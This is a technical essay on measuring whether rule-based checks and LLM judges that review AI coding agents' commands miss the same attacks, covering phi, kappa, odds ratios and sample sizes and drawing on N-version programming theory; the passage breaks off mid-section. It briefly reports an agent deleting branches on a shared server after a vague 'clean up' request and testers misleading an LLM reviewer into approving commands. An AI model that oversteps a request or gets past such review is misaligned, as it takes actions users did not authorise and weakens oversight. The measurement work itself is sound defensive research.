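# Do LLM-based and conventional security checks miss the same attacks? Measuring correlated failure in layered defences

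## Two kinds of security check and the case for stacking them

A security check takes an input, such as a file, a software package, a piece of source code or a command that a computer is about to run, and decides whether to let it through. For decades most checks relied on descriptions of known threats and flaws that people had prepared. For example, an antivirus engine compares a file with the signatures of known malware, and a static analyser searches source code for known kinds of flaw without running it. Large language models (LLMs) have made it practical to have a model read the input and judge it. Developers now often run both kinds of check, in the hope that each will catch what the other lets through. How much protection the pair gives depends on whether they miss the same attacks, which can't be determined by testing each check alone.

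A *conventional check* is a detector that reaches its verdict without a language model. The term covers signatures, rule sets, static analysers and classifiers trained on fixed features of the input, such as the size of a file or the system functions it calls. A *model-based check* takes its verdict from an LLM that reads the input. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose LLM prompted to give that verdict, such as allow or block.

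### A text rule and an LLM judge

AI coding agents offer a simple example of both kinds of check. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer. One wrong command can delete files or publish a password, so developers put a check between the agent and the computer.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepts rules about how a command begins. OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Rules*, gives the example of a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. Codex splits each command into words and, if the first three match the rule, asks the user before running it. The command `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` also displays a proposed change, but the rule does not match it because an option separates `pr` from `view`. OpenAI lists this as a case the rule does not cover. Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code has similar rules, warns in its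 documentation that a rule covers the form of a command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source system that applies the same principle with a bigger rule set, 170 rules for agent actions. Each rule specifies a text pattern, the types of action it applies to, a risk level and a verdict. For example, one rule blocks forced deletion of a whole directory tree, while another only warns when a command requests administrator rights. If several rules match, the most severe verdict applies. If none match and a separate scan for risky patterns also finds nothing, the system allows the action by default.

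AgentTrust also contains an LLM judge, and Yang prints its prompt. The judge receives the action type, the tool, a description, the command text and its parameters, and any available session context. It grades how much data the action could expose, how far it could affect the system, whether it endangers credentials, whether it goes beyond the task and how hard it would be to undo. It then returns allow, warn, block or review, with a confidence score and a one- or two-sentence explanation. The prompt contains no pattern for a dangerous deletion, so the model has to rely on its training to recognise one.

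Some judges see more than the command. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The designers remove the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that neither can persuade the reviewer to approve an action. In one of their cases, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. The deletion command was ordinary. The reason to stop it was that the request was vague and may have meant only local copies, which a rule that checks only the command's text cannot detect. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, and as a system that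 "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. Unlike a rule, an LLM may give different answers to the same command.

### Why the blind spots might differ, and why they might not

Yang's second paper on the same system, *AgentTrust: A Self-Improving Trust Layer for AI-Agent Actions* (2026), makes the best-developed argument that the two kinds of check miss different attacks. It divides dangerous actions into two types. A lexical threat contains a fixed piece of dangerous text, such as a command to erase the whole disk, which a pattern can find. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action on the surface but differs in its destination, content or scope. For example, a program may use much the same command to send usage statistics to its maker or a customer database to a thief. Any rule strict enough to block the theft would also block the statistics,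 so Yang argues that writing more rules does not help. Adding a pack of extra cloud rules did not change the results for the semantic categories.

Rules might also catch some attacks that a good judge lets through, which matters as much as what rules miss if the judge is the stronger check. A rule applies in the same way to the thousandth command of a session as to the first, and persuasive text around the command has no effect on it. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers found ways to mislead the LLM reviewer into approving commands. Rules should therefore be more likely than the judge to miss attacks with novel wording, but less likely to miss a familiar danger presented in a reassuring context.

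The reasons to expect shared blind spots are more numerous but less tidy. The most basic is missing context. A command that installs a package contains the package's name but none of its code. If the harm is in the code, a rule and a judge that receive only the command both lack the necessary information, and interpreting the command better doesn't help much. Disguised content can cause a similar problem. AgentTrust rewrites some encoded commands into plain text before the rules run, but Yang calls this step incomplete by design, and where it fails, the judge may receive the same opaque string as the rules.

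Language is another shared weakness. Both the patterns and the judge's prompt in the first AgentTrust are built around English, as Yang acknowledges. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that if a chatbot's input filter cannot parse Telugu written in Latin letters, its output filter probably cannot either. They also expect checks built from the same model family to fail together. Rules and LLM judges could also miss the same attacks if the person who wrote the rules and the LLM both learned what an attack looks like from the same published incidents. An attack unlike any of those would be new to both.

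All of this is reasoning from design. It makes some overlap likely and complete overlap unlikely, which leaves a very wide range.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A *miss* is a harmful input that a check does not stop, and a *false alarm* is a harmless input that it flags. The miss rate is calculated over harmful inputs only and the false alarm rate over harmless inputs only, so a check can do well on one and badly on the other. If a check can also return "warn" or "review", someone has to decide which verdicts count as stopping the input. For example, "review" stops a command only if a human reviewer is available.

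Most checks have a setting that trades misses against false alarms. If a check produces a score, the setting is a *threshold*, and the check flags any input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. An LLM judge may have no visible score, but its instructions control the same trade-off. Anthropic's reviewer makes a quick first pass, instructed to err towards blocking, then takes a slower second look at whatever the first pass flagged. The second look cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses on a small set of real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. A miss rate without the matching false alarm rate is therefore of little use for judging a check.

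### The multiplication argument

A *stack* is two or more checks on the same input, arranged so that an attack gets through only if every check misses it. The argument for building one is usually based on a short calculation.

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and 1,000 attacks go through both, the first check lets 100 through. If the second misses 10% of those, 10 attacks get past both, which is 1% of the total (10% × 10%). But the second check's 10% is an average over all 1,000 attacks, and its miss rate may be different on the 100 that the first check missed. If both checks miss the same 100, the second stops no additional attacks, and the *joint miss rate*, the share of attacks that both checks miss, is 10%.

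In general:

joint miss rate = (first check's miss rate) × (second check's miss rate on the attacks the first one missed)

Two checks are *independent* if knowing that one missed an attack doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. The second factor then equals the second check's ordinary miss rate, so multiplying the two published figures gives the correct joint miss rate. The joint rate can never exceed the smaller of the two separate rates, but it can fall below their product. In this example, it would be zero if the two checks missed entirely different attacks. Stacked checks can therefore do better than independent ones, and they would if Yang's division were perfectly clean, with rules catching every lexical threat and judges every semantic one.

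Whether two checks fail independently also depends on the collection of attacks. The same rule set and judge might be close to independent on one collection and miss nearly the same cases on another.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, makes the case for pairing a layer of rules with an LLM judge over agent actions, and treats independence between the two as something to test. Darapaneni and colleagues give a version for any number of layers, in which all the miss rates are multiplied together, and illustrate it with invented detection rates. Even if layers miss attacks independently, each one helps only when it receives evidence of the attack. In their model, adding a filter on the user's request lowers the success rate of attacks hidden in documents that the system fetches later only from 80% to 76%, because the filter never receives those documents.

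An attack has to pass both checks, but a harmless input is flagged if either check objects to it, so adding a check tends to increase false alarms. Two checks that each flag 3% of harmless inputs will together flag between 3% and 6% of them, or 5.9% if their false alarms are independent. Overlap helps here, because when both checks flag the same harmless command, it counts as only one false alarm. Stacking therefore tends to improve safety but reduce usability, and the reduction can be large. In the first AgentTrust, running the judge on every action raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%, according to Yang.

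Reduced usability can also make a system less safe. Trębacz and colleagues observe that users tired of interruptions switch the protections off or write rules that permit nearly anything. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with `python`, which is enough to run any Python program.

### Products that mix the two

Few of these products keep the two kinds of check fully separate, so it is more accurate to treat them as the ends of a range. In some hybrids, an LLM helps write the rules. Codex may propose a prefix rule when it asks for permission, and the second version of AgentTrust turns the judge's past verdicts into new rules so it can call the judge less often. Such a rule is a conventional check by the definition above, since no model gives a verdict when the rule runs. But it came from a model's verdicts, so it seems unlikely to cover a type of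 attack the model never recognised.

In other hybrids, rules decide which actions the LLM reviews. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user documentation for the Codex reviewer, recommends narrow prefix rules to reduce the number of actions that need review. Claude Code also applies its permission rules before its reviewing model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this arrangement would be the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 2026. Anything that an "allow" rule lets through never reaches the model, so even a good model can't correct a mistake in the rule. Anthropic suspends the broadest allow rules in this mode for that reason. The first AgentTrust has a similar gap, since it calls the judge only when the rules return a doubtful verdict. With the default settings, an attack that matches no rule and no risk pattern goes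 ahead without reaching the judge, so there is no second miss rate to multiply by.

It also matters which check can overrule the other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a design in which an LLM's approval cannot override a mechanical rejection. Either check can stop an input, so this is a true stack. In *CARE* (2026), a system for checking shell commands, rules decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to an LLM judge, along with the evidence they found. The judge can release a command that the rules would have held, so those commands are stopped only if both checks flag them. This reduces false alarms but creates more chances for a miss. The two stages of Anthropic's reviewer combine in the same way.

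A product that contains both kinds of check may therefore not stack them in the way that multiplying their miss rates requires. Testing the argument means running both checks on the same complete harmful inputs, regardless of how the product would normally handle them, and recording each verdict separately. Comparing the verdicts shows which inputs both checks miss and how often.

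## Measuring how often both checks miss the same input

The arithmetic for comparing two sets of verdicts is short. Most misleading answers come from an earlier stage, when testers collect them.

### Collecting the verdicts

Both checks have to receive identical inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), who measured seven safeguards around a chatbot in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe the problem with attacking each safeguard separately and correlating the lists of harmful requests that get through. The attacker words a request differently for each safeguard, so two safeguards could let through the same requests even though each would have stopped the wording that got past the other. Used together, the two would then stop both wordings. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described defences that "fail on the same inputs" when the inputs were different.

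Every input also needs a label, harmful or harmless, that neither check supplied. Wrong labels distort this measurement more than an ordinary accuracy test. If a harmless command is mislabelled as an attack, two good checks will both allow it, and it will count as a joint miss. Suppose two independent checks should both miss 15 of 1,000 attacks. Ten mislabelled commands would raise that to about 25, so a 1% error in the labels would inflate the joint miss rate by about two thirds. Joint misses are usually few enough for a person to recheck all of them, along with a sample of the other attacks, since correcting only the joint misses could only lower the measured rate. Yang had an independent annotator relabel 224 agent actions and dropped the 31 on which the two labels differed. This removes errors but leaves clear-cut cases, on which both checks may do unusually well.

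A check misses different attacks at a strict threshold than at a lenient one, so testers should fix each threshold before they look at the attacks, preferably so that both checks have the same false alarm rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed set every adjustable safeguard to block 1% of 805 general instructions that appeared nowhere else in their test. Rule sets and LLM judges often have no adjustable threshold. If only one check can be adjusted, a tester can measure the other's false alarm rate and tune the adjustable one to match. If neither can be adjusted, the result describes two particular settings, and testers should report both false alarm rates with it.

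A matched rate holds only for the kind of harmless input used to set it. The safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed set to 1% included a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activity. With this classifier in place, 26% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones went unanswered, compared with 8% for the chatbot alone.

Recording each check's verdict is safer than recording the outcome. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer with each safeguard in place, and two safeguards' failures had a correlation of 1 across 800 shared prompts. Neither safeguard had blocked any prompts, so both sets of results were those of the unprotected chatbot. Alotaibi and Ahmed could tell because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard, a control that any test scoring outcomes needs.

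Testers also have to decide beforehand whether a request for human review counts as a catch. Yang reports every result both ways, because one judge asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions and the choice reversed five conclusions.

Test collections often include notes for their maintainers, and these can reveal which inputs are harmful. In Yang's collections, 126 of the 560 harmful actions had a description containing a word that revealed they were harmful. On one collection, an LLM judge missed seven of 87 harmful actions when Yang hid the descriptions and none when the judge could read them. Such notes can affect every check that reads text, so they may change how often checks miss the same input as well as each check's miss rate.

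Neither check should receive the other's verdict. Some products pass the rules' findings to the judge, as *CARE* does, so running them unmodified measures the combination rather than each check separately. Judges can also receive unintended information in ways that are harder to spot. Yang found that the software running the judges had added titles from the project's notes to their instructions. Yang collected the verdicts again without the titles, and few changed. Putting several inputs into one request may also influence the verdicts. When Yang's judges assessed about 100 actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, between 10% and 16% of their verdicts changed, though some of that may be ordinary variation in an LLM's answers.

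Hosted models can also change during a test, so the log should record which version answered each call. For one of Yang's judges, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those only the version field in the response showed the change. Without that field, Yang would have reported the combined results of two checks as the results of one.

### The two-by-two table

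The two checks' verdicts on the harmful inputs form a four-cell table. In this invented example, check A misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, check B misses 150, and both miss the same 60.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A catches | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate is 6%. If the two checks missed attacks independently, it would be 10% × 15% = 1.5%, or 15 attacks, so the pair lets through four times as many attacks as expected.

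The first row gives the *conditional miss rate*, the second factor in the general formula for the joint miss rate. B misses 60% of the attacks that A misses, compared with 15% of all attacks. This is the relevant figure for someone who already runs A and is considering adding B, because B can help only with attacks that A misses. The rate is different in the other direction, where A misses 60 of the 150 attacks that B misses, or 40%.

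### Correlation and its ceiling

Phi (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with a miss written as 1 and a catch as 0. It takes the gap between the observed joint miss rate and the one that independence predicts, and divides it by a measure of how much the two sets of results vary. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates:

φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

In the example this is (0.06 − 0.015) / 0.107 = 0.42. Independent checks have a φ of 0, and checks that tend to miss different attacks have a negative one. Turning the formula round gives the joint miss rate:

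joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate predicted by multiplying the two checks' miss rates, and the second is the correction for correlation. The identity is exact for two checks on the same inputs, and even a small correlation can make the multiplied prediction badly wrong. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and φ is 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1.9% instead of 1%. If each misses only 1%, the same φ gives about 0.11% instead of 0.01%, which is eleven times the predicted rate. Multiplication therefore predicts the lowest joint miss rates when both checks are good, which is also when a given correlation causes the largest relative error.

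φ can reach 1 only if the two checks miss exactly the same attacks, which is impossible when one misses more than the other. The highest possible value, where p₁ is the smaller miss rate, is:

φ ceiling = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

For A and B, the highest possible φ is 0.79, which would occur if B missed all 100 of the attacks that A missed. The observed 0.42 is 53% of that. Counting attacks gives the same percentage, because there were 45 more joint misses than the 15 predicted, out of a possible 85 more. Dividing by the maximum matters because two checks with very unequal miss rates can have a low φ even when one misses almost every attack that the other misses.

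### Odds ratio and kappa

The odds ratio compares B's odds of missing an attack that A missed with its odds of missing one that A caught. Of the attacks A missed, B misses 60 and catches 40, so the odds are 1.5. Of those A caught, B misses 90 and catches 810, so the odds are about 0.11. The odds ratio is therefore 13.5, whereas it would be 1 if the checks were independent. Unequal miss rates don't limit how high the odds ratio can go, so it is convenient for comparing collections of different difficulty. However, it is a poor guide to how many attacks get through, and it becomes zero or infinite if any one of the four counts is zero.

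The odds ratio also depends heavily on which inputs go into the table. If the tester added 9,000 harmless inputs that both checks correctly allow, and counted "right" and "wrong" instead of "caught" and "missed", the odds ratio would rise from 13.5 to 163.5, even though the checks' behaviour on attacks had not changed. False alarms therefore belong in a separate table that includes only harmless inputs.

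A and B agree on 87% of attacks, either both missing or both catching them. Independent checks with A's and B's miss rates would agree on 78%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41.

Researchers who compare image classifiers with people call the same statistic *error consistency*. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of inputs on which one classifier copies the other's result, assuming it answers independently on the rest and the two are equally accurate. For unequal accuracy, the paper derives a correction factor. With that correction and A as the source, B's results in this example look as if B had copied A on half of the attacks and independently missed 20% of the rest. With B as the source, the share copied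 is only 35%, so this is a way to picture kappa and not evidence of how the checks work. Like φ, kappa has a lower maximum when the miss rates differ, here 0.77. It is also zero whenever one of the checks makes no mistakes, however the other performs.

### What the second check adds

*Added coverage* measures how many more attacks the stack would stop with B in it, which none of these coefficients gives directly. B catches 40 of the 100 attacks that A misses, which lowers the miss rate from 10% to 6%. If the two checks failed independently, B would have caught 85 of the 100. The correlation here is substantial, but as Alotaibi and Ahmed note, correlation reduces the gain from a second check without removing it.

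A check's added coverage depends on which checks are already in place. Adding A to B would catch 90 attacks that B misses. But a check that adds a lot to one other check might add nothing to a stack of four, however accurate it is alone. A new check can also flag harmless inputs that the existing checks let through, so these should be counted too.

Yang's measure, *multiplication-equivalent layers*, turns the joint miss rate into a number of checks. If n independent checks each missed a share g of attacks, all of them would miss a share gⁿ. Solving for n gives:

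layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two checks is √(p₁p₂). For A and B, g is 12.2%, and ln(0.06) / ln(0.122) = 1.34. Together, A and B miss as many attacks as 1.34 independent checks would if each had a miss rate of 12.2%.

Two checks can count as more than one layer even when their misses overlap completely. If B missed everything that A missed, the joint miss rate would be A's 10%, which is lower than the typical 12.2%, so the formula would give 1.10. This is the lowest result the pair can have, or its floor. The floor rises as the separate miss rates move apart, so a result of 1.8 may be close to independence for one pair and close to complete overlap for another. Yang therefore also reports how far a pair's result is along the range from its floor to the full number of checks. For A and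 B, it is 27% of the way.

φ was 53% of the way to its ceiling, about halfway between independence and complete overlap. This differs from the result for the number of layers because φ rises in proportion to the number of attacks both checks miss beyond what independence predicts, while the number of layers depends on the logarithm of the miss rate. An increase in the joint miss rate from 1.5% to 6% accounts for about half of the possible extra misses but removes nearly three quarters of the benefit of multiplying. Anyone who writes that two checks "overlap by half" should say which scale they are using.

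A high number of layers doesn't guarantee good protection, either. Two independent checks that each miss half of all attacks count as exactly two layers but let 25% of attacks through, while A and B count as only 1.34 layers and let 6% through.

| Statistic | If independent | Observed | Most overlap possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 1.5% | 6% | 10% |
| B's miss rate on A's misses | 15% | 60% | 100% |
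| φ | 0 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 13.5 | infinite |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| A's misses that B catches | 85 | 40 | 0 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2 | 1.34 | 1.10 |

### Other measures of diversity

Machine learning researchers faced the same problem when they began to combine classifiers. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) lists ten statistics for how differently the members of a group make mistakes. Four compare pairs of members. One of these is the correlation above, and another is Yule's Q, which rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1 and is 0.86 for A and B. The disagreement measure is the share of inputs that exactly one member gets right, here 13%, and the double-fault measure is the share that both get wrong, here 6%. The other six statistics describe the whole group, for example by how much the number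 of correct members varies between inputs.

They then tested whether such statistics predict how well a group performs by majority vote. In simulations where all members were equally accurate and every pair was equally dependent, the measures closely tracked the group's improvement over its best member. The relationship was much weaker in 14,700 trios of real classifiers built from breast cancer data, where no measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the improvement from majority voting. They concluded that diversity was worth having but that nobody yet knew how to measure it in a way that helps build a better group.

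Part of this difficulty doesn't apply to a security stack, because the stack fails when every check misses an attack, not when a majority do. On a table of attacks, the double-fault measure of a pair of checks is their joint miss rate, which is already the failure rate of a stack made of those two checks. The coefficients are still useful for comparing pairs, but a high or low φ should never replace the count of attacks that got through.

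With three or more checks, knowing how often each pair misses the same attack doesn't determine how often all of them do. Suppose three checks each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and each pair misses 10 together, exactly as independence predicts. Independence also predicts that all three miss one attack together, but the real number could be anything from zero to ten, because the three pairs might miss the same 10 attacks or have none in common. Testers have to count the attacks that all three miss from the verdicts. The formula for layers still works, with g as the geometric mean of all three miss rates.

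### How many attacks a test needs

Joint misses are rare, and the precision of the estimated joint miss rate depends mostly on their number. With 60 joint misses in 1,000 attacks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 4.6% to 7.7%. Putting these limits into the formula gives between 1.22 and 1.47 layers. With six joint misses in 100 attacks, the interval would be 2.2% to 12.6%, which gives between about 1.0 and 1.8 layers and covers most of the range between complete overlap and independence.

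Testers usually calculate intervals for φ and kappa with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the tested inputs, allowing repeats and keeping the two verdicts on each input together, and recalculate the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, intervals for kappa were still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. When there were few inputs and mistakes were rare, the estimates also tended to be too low, because many redrawn samples contained no mistakes by one classifier, which forces kappa to zero. Small tests of good checks may therefore make the checks look more independent than they are.

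Repeating a measurement shows this instability. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against an unprotected chatbot that gave in to about 15 of 100 harmful requests. The correlation between runs was 0.50 for one pair, 0.24 for another and 0.17 for the last. After two runs they had only the 0.50, and they say stopping there would have led them to a cleaner but false conclusion.

Sometimes a test finds no joint misses. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated a rule for interpreting such results, for surgeons who reported no complications. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability 3/n has roughly a 5% chance of not happening in n cases.

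If A and B had no joint misses in 100 attacks, the true joint miss rate could therefore still be 3%, twice what independence predicts. The data would give a lower bound of about 1.7 on the number of layers, but no estimate. The result would not be surprising, because independent checks with these miss rates would have no joint misses 22% of the time. Showing that a joint miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no joint misses.

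All of these figures assume that the attacks are independent. But a collection may contain dozens of variants of a few originals, and a check that misses one variant will probably miss others from the same original. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 400 texts, a success rate of 90% and a mild similarity between texts from the same person. The interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate with ten texts per person, and 9.3 points with 50. For the same reason, it is better to collect more families of attack, each made up of an original and its variants, than more variants within each family. When variants are unavoidable, the bootstrap should draw whole families instead of single attacks.

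### Why "no significant correlation" is not independence

Suppose someone tests A and B on only 100 attacks. A misses 10 and B misses 15, as expected, but by chance they have only three misses in common. If the true joint miss rate is 6%, a sample of 100 will contain three or fewer joint misses about one time in seven. Fisher's exact test, the standard test of association for small tables, gives a p-value of 0.17. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the correlation between the checks' misses is not statistically significant.

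It would be wrong to report that the checks fail independently, because the observed joint miss rate is still double the prediction. An approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.6 to 12, so the data are compatible with both a slight tendency to miss different attacks and an association nearly as strong as the true one. The sample was too small to distinguish between these.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) criticises this error in medicine. One of its examples is a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. The error is especially convenient in security because people who build layered defences hope to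 find that the checks fail independently, and a smaller test makes a "non-significant" result more likely.

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no association, whereas an *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the association is large enough to matter. If the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption, we can conclude that any association is smaller than a stated size. We can't conclude that it is exactly zero, but *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* explains that it almost never is.

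The common version, described for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), uses two one-sided tests. The tester chooses an upper and a lower bound in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. One test has to rule out values above the upper bound, and the other has to rule out values below the lower one. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) provides several versions for tables of counts, with R code.

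The bounds are hard to choose, but converting them to joint miss rates helps. With A's and B's miss rates, an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 corresponds to a joint miss rate between about 0.9% and 2.4%, compared with the 1.5% that independence predicts. A team that could tolerate 2.4% might accept those bounds. The test would then need at least about 490 attacks for a 90% interval to fit between them, and about 1,550 for an 80% chance of passing if the checks were independent. These sample sizes are approximate, and they rise quickly as the checks improve because joint misses become rarer.

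Yang tried this for four pairs, each a rule set and an LLM judge. The main criterion was that the interval for the odds ratio fall between 0.5 and 2, and no pair met it. Three pairs had so few misses that the interval would have been too wide even if the observed odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth had enough data, but its interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35, extending below the 0.5 limit.

All four pairs did pass a looser criterion, a φ between −0.30 and 0.30. This range is generous, since at a φ of 0.30, A and B would have a joint miss rate of 4.7%, three times the prediction. As a planned control for this case, Yang ran the same test on pairs of LLM judges. One pair passed even though its odds ratio was 8.5 and the two judges clearly missed the same actions. Because the looser criterion did not distinguish such a pair from an independent one, Yang discarded the criterion and reported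 that the test had detected no correlation between rules and judges but had not established independence.

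## Telling hard inputs apart from a shared weakness

If some attacks are hard for almost any check to recognise, separately built checks will tend to miss those and catch the rest. Two checks may also miss the same attacks because they share a particular weakness, for example if an LLM judge and the author of a rule set learned from the same published incidents. Either cause produces a positive φ, so a single two-by-two table isn't enough to distinguish them.

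Checks can miss the same attacks because those attacks are hard to detect or because the checks share a weakness, and the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one of the checks may remove a shared weakness, but it does little about attacks that are just as hard for the replacement to detect. Software engineers worked out the theory behind this distinction in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and reactor software safer by having several teams write the same program.

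### Why separately built checks fail together

In N-version programming, each team writes its program from the same specification, without contact with the others. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong on the same input.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this was too much to hope for. They considered all the programs that a population of programmers might write to a specification. For each input, some proportion of those programs would give a wrong answer. Eckhardt and Lee call this proportion the intensity, but later authors call it *difficulty*. For security checks, the difficulty of an attack is the proportion of comparable checks that would miss it.

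Suppose we pick two checks at random from such a population and give both of them an attack with difficulty θ. Each misses it with probability θ and, because we picked them separately, both miss it with probability θ². The joint miss rate for a whole collection of attacks is the average of θ², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

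The first term is the rate that multiplication predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every attack is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

For example, suppose that 10% of attacks have a difficulty of 82% and the other 90% have a difficulty of 2%. Each check then misses 10% of all attacks, so multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual rate is 6.8%:

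0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676

The reason is that 82% of the attacks that get past the first check are hard ones, which the second check will probably miss too. More checks of the same kind would help even less. A third would lower the share of attacks that get through to 5.5%, and a fourth would lower it to 4.5%.

In this example φ is 0.64, although the checks are independent among the hard attacks and among the easy ones. The correlation comes entirely from mixing the two groups. A tester who left out the hard attacks would measure a φ of 0 without any change to the checks, which is one reason results from one collection of attacks may not hold for another.

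Even inputs that few programs fail on can greatly reduce the benefit of combining programs. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which no input makes more than 10% of programs fail and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs makes failure about 100 times rarer, but if the programs failed independently, it would be more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, when five would be enough under independence.

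The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs we might have picked. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs even if the average pair does not. We can therefore use the theory to estimate how an untested pair will behave, but we still need to test that pair to find out whether its programs fail on the same inputs.

### Why unlike checks might do better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so that what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the two versions come from different methods, each attack has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

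joint miss rate = (A's average difficulty) × (B's average difficulty) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose A misses 18% of one half of the attacks and 2% of the other half, while B does the reverse. Each still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate on either half is 18% × 2%, or 0.36%. The pair therefore lets through about a third as many attacks as the 1% expected under independence. φ is only −0.07 here, which a tester could easily dismiss.

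Pairing A with another check that has the same strengths and weaknesses would give a joint miss rate of 1.64%, more than four times as high. This comparison is the theoretical case for combining unlike checks, and it doesn't require a negative covariance. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that if using A twice would work as well as using B twice, using each once works better, provided the two methods don't have exactly the same weaknesses. If one method is much better than the other, using the better one twice may work better than using each once.

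They illustrated the theory with an experiment on railway signalling software. The experiment's designers planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained students to look for them, either by checking the code or by testing the program. The analysis included 27 code checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were much harder for one group than for the other. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

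| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, allowing for difficulty | 19.9% | 17.9% |

On the second program, a checker and a tester missed fewer faults together than independence predicts. On the first, they missed slightly more than it predicts, but still fewer than two people using the same method. Littlewood and colleagues calculated these joint rates rather than observing real pairs. They multiplied the two groups' miss rates for each fault and averaged the results, which assumes that a checker and a tester are independent on any single fault and so leaves out any shared weakness beyond the difficulty of the fault. The sign of the covariance also depends on only eight faults per program.

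Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call diversity "forced" when a project imposes different methods or tools rather than hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. Combining a rule set with an LLM judge is forced diversity. Yang divides threats into lexical ones, which rules find easily, and semantic ones, which they can't find. If threats divide this way, the covariance should be low or even negative. But missing context makes an attack hard for both the rules and the judge to detect, which raises the covariance, so the theory allows either result.

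### The test with human programmers

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a reference program.

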